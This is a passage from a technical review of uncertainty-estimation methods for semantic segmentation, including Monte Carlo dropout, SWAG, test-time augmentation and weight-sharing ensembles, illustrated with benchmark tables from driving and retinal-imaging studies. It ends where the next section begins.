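In Bayesian statistics, training data turn a prior distribution over the weights $\omega$ into a posterior distribution $p(\omega\mid X,Y)$, which gives the plausibility of each weight setting after seeing the images $X$ and labels $Y$. The ideal prediction averages over all weight settings in proportion to their plausibility. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network with millions of weights. Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member $q(\omega)$ of a simpler family of distributions. Gal and Ghahramani chose a family that matches dropout:

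$$W_i = M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(z_i),\qquad z_{i,j}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

Here $M_i$ is the learned weight matrix of layer $i$, and $z_{i,j}$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. Each column of the matrix is therefore either present with its learned values or entirely zero, so drawing weights from $q$ is the same as drawing a dropout mask. The quantity to minimise is

$$-\int q(\omega)\log p(Y\mid X,\omega)\,d\omega+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\bigr)$$

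The first term is the expected training loss under random masks, which dropout training estimates with one mask per example. The second term keeps $q$ close to the prior, and Gal and Ghahramani approximate it by a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which is ordinary weight decay. A network trained with dropout and weight decay has therefore already minimised the objective, and the $T$ passes estimate the average over $q$.

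The argument assumes dropout before every weight layer. With it, the network approximates a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability model over functions. Most segmentation networks apply dropout in only a few layers. This still has a Bayesian interpretation, but one that treats the weights of all other layers as known exactly, so the passes show uncertainty only about the layers with dropout.

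Weight decay must also match the prior. For classification, the derivation gives $\lambda = p\,l^2/(2N)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay, $l$ is the prior's length-scale, and $N$ is the number of training examples. Doubling the training set under the same prior therefore halves the required decay. Developers usually choose both the decay and the dropout rate for accuracy instead.

Even when these conditions hold, the closest distribution in the family may approximate the posterior poorly. The masks switch units off independently, and each column of weights either keeps its learned values or is set to zero. This is consistent with Fort and colleagues' finding that dropout variants of one network make similar predictions.

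### A fixed rate does not shrink with more data

Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread from a fixed dropout rate need not fall as training data accumulate, although epistemic uncertainty should. Suppose a model with one weight predicts $y=wx$, keeps the weight with probability 0.5, and trains on noise-free examples with negligible weight decay. The true weight minimises the expected squared error, so half of the passes output the correct $y$ and the other half output zero. The standard deviation between passes is therefore half of $|y|$, regardless of the number of training examples $N$. In ordinary regression, the standard deviation of a Bayesian posterior would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$.

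A large network can reduce the problem by spreading information over many units, so that no single dropout mask has much effect. In Kendall and Gal's experiment, quadrupling the training set lowered the epistemic variance by 31%, whereas the variance in ordinary regression would fall by about 75%. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that dropout uncertainty shrinks less with additional data than the uncertainty of a true posterior would.

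In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, the probabilities $p_i$ are among the quantities one could optimise, and *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) learns them during training. When the rate is set by hand, the absolute size of the spread means little. The spread can still rank pixels usefully, and AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 depend only on that ranking.

### Placement and rate in segmentation

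Setting one value to zero in a convolutional network changes the prediction little, because neighbouring positions carry much the same information and the next layer can recover the value from them. Spatial dropout disturbs the prediction more because it removes a whole feature channel across the image.

Methods called Monte Carlo dropout also apply dropout at very different depths in the network. Landgraf and colleagues add it after each of the four stages of a ResNet backbone. *Balancing Calibration and Performance* (Yao, Hadjivelichkov and colleagues, 2024) applies it throughout the network, at a rate that falls linearly from the deepest layers to zero at the shallowest. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) uses a single layer of spatial dropout just before the final classification layer.

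Higher dropout rates produce more variation but can weaken the network. In 2023, Landgraf and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+ networks at several rates on Cityscapes and on ACDC, a set of street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The mIoU values below come from single passes after 200 rounds of training with the ordinary loss, so they reflect the effect of the rate on training, not of sampling.

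| Backbone and data | No dropout | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Cityscapes | 70.0 | 69.0 | 64.3 |
| ResNet-101, Cityscapes | 74.6 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| ResNet-18, ACDC | 56.3 | 54.6 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-101, ACDC | 65.0 | 64.1 | 58.0 |

The small backbone lost much more than the large one, probably because it had fewer units to spare. Longer training helped only partly. After 500 rounds, the ResNet-101 lost nothing on Cityscapes at a dropout rate of 50%, but the ResNet-18 still lost 8.9 points on ACDC. Real-time systems tend to use small networks, so they are the least able to tolerate high dropout rates.

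Sampling can lower accuracy further, because each pass uses a network with some units missing. Averaging enough passes recovers part of the loss. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation in Videos* (Huang, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) reports that Tiramisu, a large segmentation network, reached an mIoU of 64.0% on CamVid with 50 dropout passes and 62.4% with five.

Yao and colleagues compared dropout with an ordinary network in 2024, using a small MobileNetV2 backbone on CamVid and ten passes. Dropout lowered mIoU from 66.90% to 64.34%, which they attribute to possible underfitting, and lowered ECE from 2.71 to 0.70. They also tested stochastic depth, which skips whole blocks of layers at random. A residual block adds a correction $F(x)$ to its input $x$, so the network can omit the correction and pass $x$ on:

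$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(b\,F(x)+x\bigr),\qquad b\in\{0,1\}$$

Ten passes with stochastic depth kept mIoU at 66.97% and reduced ECE to 1.23. Skipping blocks also reduces the computation per pass. If the chance of skipping rises evenly from near zero to 50% over a long chain of blocks that need equal computation, an average pass saves about a quarter of the blocks' computation. The calibration figures may be unreliable because the same table lists maximum calibration errors below the average ones, which is impossible if both use the same bins and units. The only evidence on unfamiliar scenes is a few forest images on which the uncertainty maps look plausible, without a detection score.

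### Passes that can share work

Everything before the first random layer gives the same result in every pass, so the network needs to compute it only once. If a fraction $c$ of the computation comes after that point, $T$ passes cost

$$(1-c)+T\,c$$

times as much as one ordinary pass. With 30 passes and $c=0.05$, the cost is 2.45 ordinary passes instead of 30. If the first random layer comes halfway through the computation, the cost is 15.5.

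Dropout directly before a linear final layer can even make sampling unnecessary for some purposes. Let $h_k$ be the features at a pixel, $w_{s,k}$ the weights that turn them into the score of class $s$, and $r$ the dropout rate. With the usual rescaling of the surviving channels, the average score equals the score without dropout, and its variance between passes is

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\sum_k w_{s,k}^2\,h_k^2$$

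One pass supplies every term of this formula, which saves computation but severely limits what the variance can detect. If the backbone maps a mattress onto the same features as road, $h_k$ and the variance are identical for both. Dropout in earlier layers can change the features and might expose the difference, but the network must then rerun those layers in each pass.

### Sampling weights along the training path

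SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian, draws complete sets of weights instead of masks. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues introduced it in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019). After normal training, the optimiser continues with a fairly high constant learning rate, so the weights keep moving around the low-loss region instead of settling. Developers record the weights at regular intervals and fit a Gaussian distribution to them. To limit memory, they keep the average weights $\bar\theta$, a separate variance for each weight, and the last $K$ deviations from the running average as columns of a matrix $D$. One sample is then

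$$\theta=\bar\theta+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,D\,z_2$$

where $\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}$ contains the separate variances and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are vectors of standard normal random numbers. The second part lets weights vary together in the directions in which training moved them.

SWAG needs no dropout layers and estimates epistemic uncertainty from weight settings close to those reached in training. But its Gaussian has only one peak and describes one region of low loss. Fort and colleagues found that random variants, including Gaussians fitted to a training path in much this way, were less diverse than separately trained networks. The spread also depends on the learning rate that developers choose for the recording phase.

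Each SWAG sample changes the weights from the first layer on, so the prediction passes cannot share computation. Many networks also contain batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages collected during training. These averages no longer fit once the weights change, so developers must recompute them from training images for each sample. A vehicle could not do this for every frame. It would have to store several prepared networks, as it would for an ensemble, so SWAG would mainly reduce the training needed.

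### Varying the image instead of the network

Test-time augmentation leaves the network unchanged and alters the image. For each alteration $\tau_k$, such as a mirror reflection, the network segments the altered image, and the inverse $\tau_k^{-1}$ moves the result back into place. The average over $K$ alterations is

$$\bar p=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tau_k^{-1}\bigl(f(\tau_k(x))\bigr)$$

Disagreement between the aligned predictions shows how sensitive the network is to changes that should not matter. Researchers often class this disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty because it responds to noise, boundaries and small structures, but it can also reflect gaps in what the network has learned. It does not estimate what a differently trained network would predict.

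The alterations must suit the images. Photographs of a retina can be rotated to any angle, but an upside-down street is itself unfamiliar, so driving systems have to use milder changes such as mirroring and scaling. Training on the same alterations teaches the network to give consistent answers under them, which weakens the uncertainty signal. The method fails on any object that the network labels as road in every version of the image.

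For street scenes, *Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Some and Namboodiri, 2024) compared ten dropout passes with five image scales from 0.5 to 1.5. It used existing networks trained on Cityscapes and measured how well entropy identified the pixels they labelled wrongly. These networks make many more errors on the night scenes in Dark Zurich.

| Network and images | AUROC, one pass | AUROC, ten dropout passes | AUROC, five scales |
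|---|---|---|---|
| DRN D-22, Cityscapes | 0.934 | not tested | 0.944 |
| SegFormer-B5, Cityscapes | 0.923 | 0.924 | 0.946 |
| OneFormer ConvNeXt-L, Cityscapes | 0.857 | 0.871 | 0.874 |
| OneFormer ConvNeXt-L, Dark Zurich | 0.595 | 0.609 | 0.701 |

Entropy from ten dropout passes through SegFormer detected errors barely better than entropy from a single pass. Mutual information from the same ten passes did worse, at 0.852. Running the network on the image at five scales helped more, especially at night, but it takes more computation than five passes at the original size because the five images together contain 5.6 times as many pixels as the original. These scores measure detection of errors on familiar classes, not detection of unknown objects.

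### Dropout, ensembles and augmentation on retinal images

Maganti's 2026 study also reports an advantage for augmentation. Maganti trained a U-Net with a ResNet-34 backbone to separate blood vessels from background in DRIVE, a set of 40 photographs of the retina. The images were split into 16 for training, four for validation and 20 for testing, all at 512 × 512 pixels. The study compared 30 dropout passes at a rate of 30%, six versions of each image (the original plus flips and right-angle rotations), and an ensemble of five networks. The error AUROC measures how well each method's uncertainty detects wrongly labelled pixels. Dice measures overlap with the human annotation, from 0 to 1, and times are per image on an unnamed graphics card.

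| Method | Dice | ECE | Error AUROC | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 30 passes, main comparison | 0.763 | 0.035 | 0.722 | 2.65 |
| Dropout, 30 passes, cost comparison | 0.791 | 0.044 | 0.838 | 1.42 |
| Dropout, 10 passes | 0.792 | 0.042 | 0.836 | 0.47 |
| Ensemble, 2 networks | 0.768 | 0.032 | 0.803 | 1.37 |
| Ensemble, 5 networks | 0.771 | 0.031 | 0.833 | 3.90 |
| Augmentation, 6 versions | 0.768 | 0.035 | 0.881 | 0.86 |

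Maganti concludes from the main comparison that augmentation gives better uncertainty estimates than dropout and is 3.1 times as fast. But Maganti reports two different results for 30 dropout passes and doesn't explain the difference. In the second, dropout is about level with the ensemble, and ten dropout passes take roughly half as long as augmentation. Augmentation has the highest AUROC either way, but its lead over dropout could be 0.16 or only 0.04, depending on which result is used. Maganti also reports that augmentation beat dropout in all five folds of a cross-validation on the training images.

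The comparison changes the uncertainty score as well as the source of variation, using mutual information for dropout and the variance of the predictions for augmentation. Some and Namboodiri's results show how much the choice of score can matter. Dropout acts only before the last layer, so the features stay the same in every pass. Maganti notes that 30 passes on a pixel confidently labelled as background might all give a vessel probability between 0.03 and 0.08. Two passes at those extremes have a mutual information of only 0.006 nats, even if the pixel is in fact a vessel. A single ordinary pass took 0.08 seconds, so 30 dropout passes that reused the features should have taken less than the 2.65 seconds they did.

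The study focuses mainly on how to use the uncertainty estimates. A doctor could check the most uncertain pixels and leave the rest to the software. When Maganti deferred the most uncertain quarter of each image, the error rate among the remaining pixels fell from 6.40% to 1.31% with augmentation, and from 6.58% to 3.79% with dropout. Maganti describes the augmentation result as removing about 80% of the errors, which is the drop in the error rate. Because the software also keeps a quarter fewer pixels, about 85% of the errors would go to the doctor.

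A second rule multiplies the uncertainty by $1-2|\bar p-0.5|$, which gives priority to pixels whose average probability is close to 0.5. With dropout, this rule reduced the error rate among accepted pixels by 48.8% while deferring 10.9% of pixels. A fixed threshold on the uncertainty alone reduced it by 26.5% and deferred 33.4%. The rule suits known classes with blurred borders, but it could be harmful for unknown objects because it gives low priority to pixels on which the network is confident on average. Maganti identifies confident errors, such as thin vessels labelled as background, as the most important remaining failure.

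The uncertainty signal degraded less when the hospital data changed than when image quality did. The error AUROC was 0.846 and 0.835 on two other retinal datasets, close to the 0.850 on DRIVE in that test, although Dice fell by more than six points. Mild artificial noise and blur reduced the error AUROC from 0.765 to 0.648.

### Reusing earlier video frames

A camera records nearly the same scene many times a second. Huang and colleagues used this in 2018 to spread dropout sampling over time, with only one random pass per frame. They first estimate the optical flow, which is the movement of each pixel from one frame to the next, and use it to shift the previous averaged prediction into its new position. They then combine it with the current output:

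$$P_t=\alpha\,O_t+(1-\alpha)\,W(P_{t-1},F_{t-1\to t})$$

$O_t$ is the output for frame $t$, $F$ the flow, $W$ the shift, and $\alpha=0.2$. Each earlier frame therefore has 0.8 times the weight of the one after it. If the passes are independent, this weighting reduces random variation as much as a plain average of $(2-\alpha)/\alpha=9$ passes.

Between frames, dropout changes the network and the car's movement changes the image, so the average no longer estimates epistemic uncertainty alone. It is also wrong when the flow is wrong, which can happen with fast objects or objects that emerge from behind others. Huang and colleagues detect such pixels by comparing the shifted previous frame with the new one. If the brightness differs by more than 10 on a scale of 255, they raise $\alpha$ to 0.7. By the same calculation, the average for that pixel is then equivalent to only about two passes. The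 method therefore has the fewest useful samples in cases where uncertainty matters most, such as when an animal runs into the road.

On CamVid, with a GTX 1080 graphics card and the SegNet network, the version with a variable $\alpha$ took 0.18 seconds per frame, compared with 2.00 for dropout with full sampling. Its mIoU was lower, at 62.5% compared with 63.7%. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 51.6% for cyclists and from 51.4% to 45.6% for fences, but only from 95.8% to 95.4% for road. With the Tiramisu network, it took 0.37 seconds per frame, compared with 11.72 for 50 dropout passes and 1.17 for five. The paper's abstract claims a tenfold speedup over five passes, but these times give a factor of 3.2.

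Huang and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty could rank whole frames by their share of wrong pixels, measured by a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. For SegNet, reusing frames raised the correlation slightly for predictive entropy, from 0.647 to 0.662, but lowered it for mutual information, from 0.671 to 0.620. With reused frames, some of the disagreement between samples comes from movement and faulty alignment. The study did not test unknown objects. Estimating the flow took 0.13 of the 0.18 seconds, more than the single pass through SegNet, so the speed gain depends heavily on having a fast flow estimator or another use for the flow.

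## Ensembles that share weights

Dropout and test-time augmentation obtain several predictions by altering one trained network or its input. Other pseudo-ensembles have a fixed set of members, trained from the start, that share most of their weights or at least a single forward pass. Each member has some weights, units or layers of its own, which should make its predictions differ from the others'.

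Sharing weights can reduce storage (the number of weights held in memory), computation (the number of multiplications and additions per frame), or both. Several of the best-known methods mainly save storage, although computation usually matters more in a car.

### BatchEnsemble

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, give all members one weight matrix $W$ per layer. Member $i$ adds two short vectors, $r_i$ with one number per input feature and $s_i$ with one number per output feature. Its weights are

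$$\overline W_i = W\circ r_i s_i^\top$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The entry of $r_i s_i^\top$ in row $a$ and column $b$ is simply $r_{i,a}s_{i,b}$, which makes it a rank-one matrix. A member can therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse a whole input or output feature, but it cannot change one connection independently of the rest. In a convolutional layer, all members apply the same spatial filters and differ only in how they weight the channels.

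Sharing weights saves a lot of storage. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds 1,024. Five members therefore use 267,264 weights, 2% more than the same layer in a single network, whereas five separate layers would use 1,310,720.

Computation does not fall in the same way. Before the activation function, the output of member $i$ for input $x$ is

$$\overline W_i^\top x=\bigl(W^\top(x\circ r_i)\bigr)\circ s_i$$

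Each member rescales $x$ differently before multiplying it by $W$, so no member can reuse another's result. Five members need five multiplications by $W$, as many as five separate networks would.

The software can run all $M$ members in one call by placing $M$ copies of the image in a batch and giving each copy its own vectors. Wen and colleagues describe this as a single forward pass and report that four members run three times as fast as a typical ensemble of four. That speed-up depends on the processor having enough idle capacity to handle the copies in parallel. The 32 × 32 pixel photographs in CIFAR-10 leave much of a graphics card idle, but a full street image may not, so the gain would probably be smaller in a car. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), a study of industrial images, also notes that adding members increases the amount of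 computation, as it does in a deep ensemble.

In the 2020 experiments with a widened ResNet-32, BatchEnsemble raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from the single network's 78.32% to 80.32%, while separately trained networks reached 81.02%. Wen and colleagues trained BatchEnsemble for 50% more iterations than the single network because each member saw only part of every training batch.

### Masksembles

Monte Carlo dropout draws a new random mask for every pass. Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020), in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that this makes the predictions too similar, because each unit has to work in combination with any other. Their method fixes a few masks before training:

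1. Choose the number of masks, for instance four, and a scale $S$. Each mask keeps a random selection of $1/S$ of a layer's channels and sets the rest to zero.
2. During training, pick one of the masks at random for each image.
3. At prediction, run the network once with each mask and average the results.

The scale determines how much the masks overlap. In a large layer, two random masks both keep about $1/S^2$ of the channels, and at least one of them keeps $2/S-1/S^2$. The overlap, measured as intersection over union, is therefore

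$$\frac{1/S^2}{2/S-1/S^2}=\frac{1}{2S-1}$$

At $S=1$ all masks are identical and the members form a single network. The overlap between masks is one third at $S=2$ and one fifth at $S=3$. When $S$ is very large, the members share almost nothing, as in a deep ensemble. With very many masks, training rarely uses the same one twice, and the method becomes ordinary dropout at a rate of $1-1/S$.

Reducing the overlap between masks requires either larger layers or smaller members. On CIFAR-10, a Wide-ResNet-16-4 with four masks matched four separate networks in accuracy (92%) and in AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers (0.94), but it was 2.3 times the size of an ordinary network. On ImageNet, Durasov and colleagues kept a ResNet-50 at its normal size. Lowering the overlap from 0.7 to 0.2 cut accuracy from 72% to 70%, while four separate networks reached 74%. The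 same change improved ECE from 0.03 to 0.02, which matched the ensemble. Their claim of performance "on par with Ensembles" therefore holds on ImageNet for calibration but not for accuracy.

Masksembles needs one run per mask, but in principle it could need much less computation. With $S=2$ and masks on both the inputs and the outputs of a layer, each member uses only a quarter of the weights, so four members would need no more multiplications than the full layer. To save this computation, the software would have to skip the masked channels instead of computing them and multiplying by zero, which Durasov and colleagues leave to future work.

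*Efficient Ensemble Model Generation for Uncertainty Estimation with Bayesian Approximation in Segmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example of saving storage but not computation. Their method stores two versions of FC-DenseNet 103, a segmentation network, divides each into 11 blocks, and chooses every block at random from one version or the other. This gives $2^{11}=2{,}048$ possible combinations. On CamVid, mIoU rose from 66.4% for their single network to 67.4%, but each prediction required 50 passes because it averaged 50 combinations.

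### MIMO: several images in, several predictions out

A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network produces all its members' predictions in one forward pass. In *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) observe that a network can lose 70–80% of its connections without its predictions getting worse, and they use that spare capacity to fit several members into one network.

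For three members, the first layer takes three images stacked together, and the last layer has three heads. During training the three images are different, and each head is trained to classify a different one. Features from the other two images do not help with that classification, so training tends to divide the network's units among the three tasks. At prediction time the network receives the same image three times, and each head produces a separate prediction for it. In a Wide ResNet-28-10, the wider first and last layers added about 0.03% to the stored weights and 0.01% to the computation.

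When Havasi and colleagues varied one input at a time, almost every unit responded to just one input. The members' predictions differed as much as those of separately trained networks. But the members share the network's capacity, and each becomes less accurate as their number grows. This is a drawback for real-time systems, whose small networks have less capacity to divide among members.

Segmentation networks pose a further difficulty because many have skip connections that carry fine detail from early layers directly to late ones. In *Probabilistic MIMO U-Net* (2023), Baumann, Roßberg and Schmitt were concerned that these connections would let one member overpower the others, so they gave each member its own first and last layers and shared only the middle of a U-Net. They tested this design on tasks that predict a number for each pixel rather than a class. For distances in indoor photographs,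 a network with two members took 4 milliseconds per prediction and had a mean error of 0.020, while an ensemble of five U-Nets took 14 milliseconds and had a mean error of 0.012. For a vegetation index estimated from radar images, going from two members to four raised the error from 0.121 to 0.129.

The members compete less for capacity if they sometimes receive the same image during training, because they can then share features. When Baumann and colleagues did this with a probability of 0.7, the mean error on the indoor photographs fell from 0.020 to 0.014. The members' predictions also became more alike, and the network underestimated its epistemic uncertainty.

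### Packed-Ensembles

*Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage et al., 2022) separates the ensemble members explicitly, using grouped convolutions. An ordinary convolution computes each output channel from all the input channels, whereas a grouped convolution divides the channels into groups and computes each output channel only from the inputs in its own group. If each member has its own group from the first layer to the last, one pass through the network runs several small, independent networks. The members share no weights, so Packed-Ensembles are deep ensembles of narrow networks.

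Suppose that an ordinary layer has $C$ input channels, $C'$ output channels and $k\times k$ filters. The designer widens it by a factor $\alpha$, divides it among $M$ members, and may split each member into $\gamma$ further groups. The number of weights is

$$M\cdot\frac{\alpha C}{M}\cdot\frac{\alpha C'}{M}\cdot\frac{k^2}{\gamma}=\frac{\alpha^2}{M\gamma}\;C\,C'\,k^2$$

With $M=4$, $\alpha=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the ensemble has as many weights as the ordinary layer, and each member is half as wide. Raising $\gamma$ to 2 halves the number of weights. Setting $\alpha=M$ gives the full deep ensemble. The layer applies each weight once at every image position, so the number of multiplications changes by the same factor as the number of weights.

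In 2022, Laurent and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, using four members for each. The detection test used maximum softmax probability to identify unfamiliar images, which were photographs of house numbers. All figures are averages of five training runs, and the last column shows results of the same detection test with a smaller network.

| Method | Stored weights, millions (ResNet-50) | Multiply-adds, billions (ResNet-50) | Accuracy, % (ResNet-50) | FPR95, % (ResNet-50) | FPR95, % (ResNet-18) |
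|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 23.52 | 1.30 | 95.1 | 23.6 | 33.8 |
| BatchEnsemble | 23.63 | 5.19 | 93.9 | 20.1 | 32.1 |
| Masksembles | 23.81 | 5.19 | 95.3 | 22.1 | 27.8 |
| MIMO | 23.59 | 1.30 | 95.4 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 14.55 | 1.00 | 95.9 | 14.4 | 23.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.08 | 5.19 | 96.0 | 15.5 | 18.0 |

BatchEnsemble and Masksembles need about as much storage as one network but as much computation as four. Only MIMO and Packed-Ensembles save both storage and computation. Packed-Ensembles detected unfamiliar images about as well as the deep ensemble with the larger network, but clearly less well with the ResNet-18, probably because its members were too narrow. BatchEnsemble was less accurate than a single network here, unlike in the 2020 tests by Wen and colleagues, so its benefit appears to depend on the training recipe. The comparison comes from the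 inventors of Packed-Ensembles and concerns whole small photographs, so it gives no direct evidence about unknown objects within a street scene.

### One backbone with several heads

Developers can also attach several heads to one backbone, so that the backbone runs only once per image. *Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification* (2019) describes a simple method: train a complete network, freeze its backbone, and train more heads on the same data, each from a new random initialization. The prediction is the average of the heads' class probabilities.

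Let $T$ be the time for one ordinary pass and $s$ the backbone's share of it. The backbone takes $sT$ and each head takes $(1-s)T$, so $M$ heads that run one after another take

$$sT+M(1-s)T=T\bigl(s+M(1-s)\bigr)$$

With $s=0.8$ and five heads, the total is $1.8T$, compared with $5T$ for five separate networks. To run at 30 frames a second, an ordinary pass could take up to 18 milliseconds with the shared network, but only 6.6 with separate ones. The saving depends heavily on $s$. If the head accounts for half the time, five heads take $3T$.

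Sharing a backbone has a similar drawback to dropout before the last layer. All heads receive the same features, so if the backbone does not distinguish an unknown object from road, the heads cannot either, however many there are. In a deep ensemble, another member's backbone might still distinguish them.

Suppose a backbone has a 20% chance of confusing an unknown object with a known class. Five heads that share this backbone still have a 20% chance of making the mistake, while five separate backbones that err independently have only a 0.03% chance of all making it. The true difference is smaller because real backbones do not err independently.

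Even where the features differ, heads tend to agree. In 2020, Havasi and colleagues trained image classifiers with several output layers on one shared network and found that the output layers made nearly identical predictions on all test images. Members disagreed more in BatchEnsemble and in TreeNet, whose members share the input and the first two of three groups of layers, but their predictions were still significantly correlated. Segmentation heads may differ more because they are larger.

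### Ten heads, ten dropout passes and ten networks

In *A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification*, Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues (2024) compared a ten-head network against dropout sampling and a deep ensemble, all using SegFormer-B2, a transformer network for segmentation. They trained the ten heads together with one shared backbone, updating a single head per training batch. The deep ensemble had ten networks with randomly initialized heads, but all their backbones started from ImageNet weights.

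The results below are for the Cityscapes validation images. A pixel counts as uncertain if its predictive entropy is above the average for its image.

| Method | mIoU, % | ECE | Wrong pixels marked uncertain, % | Time per image, ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 77.2 | 0.033 | 39.5 | 17.9 |
| Ten dropout passes, 20% rate | 75.9 | 0.007 | 42.4 | 177.1 |
| Ten dropout passes, 50% rate | 66.2 | 0.028 | 48.5 | 177.0 |
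| Ten heads | 77.2 | 0.037 | 45.6 | 132.3 |
| Ten networks | 78.4 | 0.033 | 41.6 | 667.5 |

Ten heads with shared weights flagged more of the wrong pixels as uncertain than an ensemble of ten networks did, but they also flagged more of the correct ones. The share of pixels that were either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain was 79.7% for both the heads and the single network, and 79.8% for the ensemble.

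The heads had a clearer advantage in a version of the network that also estimated distances. They marked 69.6% of wrong pixels, compared with 60.9% for ten networks and 59.2% for one. The combined share was 84.4%, compared with 82.8% for the ensemble. Predictive entropy can reveal such errors even when the members agree, because a shared backbone can still represent a blurred boundary as ambiguous. The study measured errors on familiar classes and did not test unknown objects.

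Landgraf and colleagues also tested this two-task network on street scenes with artificial fog and rain, but only as a single network and as a deep ensemble. In the thickest fog, the single network reached an mIoU of 60.9% and marked 59.3% of its wrong pixels as uncertain, while the ensemble reached 63.9% and marked 64.4%. It remains an open question whether a shared backbone retains this advantage in bad weather.

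The speed advantage of multiple heads is smaller than it first appears. Ten heads took 7.4 times as long as one network, which corresponds to $s=0.29$ in the formula above, so the heads and the processing of their outputs made up about 71% of an ordinary pass. Handling ten full maps of class probabilities probably accounted for part of that share, because the same backbone with ten heads for distance alone took only 5.2 times as long as with one. At $s=0.29$, two heads would take about 31 milliseconds and three about 43, so only two would fit between frames at 30 frames a second.

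Landgraf and colleagues report a time of 667.5 milliseconds for the deep ensemble. Ten passes of 17.9 milliseconds would take only 179, close to the time for ten dropout passes, and they do not explain the difference. Using ten heads saves 80% of the reported ensemble time, but only 26% of the 179 milliseconds. They do not name the graphics card.

### Heads that receive different features

Predictions from different heads can vary more if the heads do not all use the same features. Kushibar, Campello and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Ensembles*, attach ten heads at successive depths of a U-Net for medical images. A single pass through the network produces all ten predictions, and the early heads use features that later layers have not yet processed.

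Layer Ensembles and an ensemble of five separate U-Nets had similar Dice overlap when outlining breast masses in mammograms and heart structures in magnetic resonance scans. Layer Ensembles scored 0.872 on breast masses and 0.903 on hearts, and the ensemble scored 0.870 and 0.896. The negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes, was lower (better) for Layer Ensembles on breast masses, at 0.306 compared with 0.615, and slightly lower for the ensemble on hearts, at 0.157 compared with 0.173.

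The results for the uncertainty scores are more mixed. Kushibar and colleagues summed each score over an image and measured how well the totals ranked the images by Dice. On heart scans, the rank correlation for mutual information had a magnitude of 0.433 with the ensemble but only 0.207 with Layer Ensembles. The sign printed for Layer Ensembles would also mean that higher uncertainty accompanied better outlines, the reverse of what one would expect, so it may be a misprint.

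A score designed for the method did much better. It compares the outlines from each pair of neighbouring heads and summarises their agreement over the depth of the network. Its correlation with Dice was 0.649 on heart scans and 0.785 on breast masses, where it equalled the ensemble's best result. A doctor could use this score to choose which scans to check, but it gives only one number per image, so a self-driving car could not use it to locate an unknown object on the road. Early heads are weaker, which also makes them disagree with later ones, and the best results came from ignoring the first three heads for breast masses and the first five for hearts.

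*Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Galesso, Bravo and colleagues, 2022) presents MOoSe, a method that varies how much of a pixel's surroundings each head uses. The segmentation network DeepLabV3 contains a pyramid of parallel convolutions, some covering a pixel's close neighbourhood and others a much wider area. MOoSe adds a head to each convolution and trains these heads without changing the main network. If an object resembles a car in its wider setting but not up close, the heads would disagree.

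Unlike the studies above, this one tested unknown objects directly. The figures below are for DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-50 backbone and use the entropy of the averaged prediction.

| Method | StreetHazards AUPR, % | StreetHazards FPR95, % | BDD-Anomaly AUPR, % | BDD-Anomaly FPR95, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 11.89 | 22.07 | 10.23 | 20.64 |
| Several ordinary heads | 12.59 | 21.10 | 10.62 | 23.51 |
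| Deep ensemble | 13.43 | 20.62 | 11.39 | 19.31 |
| MOoSe | 15.43 | 19.89 | 12.59 | 19.27 |

Ordinary heads on a shared backbone achieved 45% of the deep ensemble's improvement in AUPR on StreetHazards and 34% on BDD-Anomaly. With a larger ResNet-101 backbone, they achieved 67% and 87%. On BDD-Anomaly, they raised more false alarms at the 95% threshold (FPR95) than a single head did with either backbone. Heads that share a backbone therefore detect unknown objects less well than a deep ensemble, though how much less varies with the network and the measure.

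MOoSe had a higher AUPR than the deep ensemble in all four of these comparisons, although it uses only one backbone. In one StreetHazards scene, a single network confidently labelled a large unknown object as a car, and the predictions of a deep ensemble's members mostly agreed. MOoSe's heads gave differing predictions, and the entropy map highlighted most of the object. However, with the ResNet-101, MOoSe's FPR95 on StreetHazards was 21.69%, slightly worse than the 21.42% of a single head. MOoSe also marked the rear of an unusual pick-up truck as uncertain, although the truck belonged to a known class.

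The choice of score mattered about as much as the choice of ensemble. When Galesso and colleagues replaced entropy with the highest class score before the softmax, a single head with the ResNet-50 reached an AUPR of 13.57% on StreetHazards, slightly above the deep ensemble's 13.43% with entropy. The single head's FPR95 was worse, at 23.27%.

They also added MOoSe to Lawin, a transformer network with a similar pyramid. With entropy as the uncertainty score, AUPR rose from 18.22% to 19.90% on StreetHazards and from 10.94% to 11.89% on BDD-Anomaly. FPR95 fell by less than one percentage point on both.

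## Deterministic methods based on distance and density in feature space

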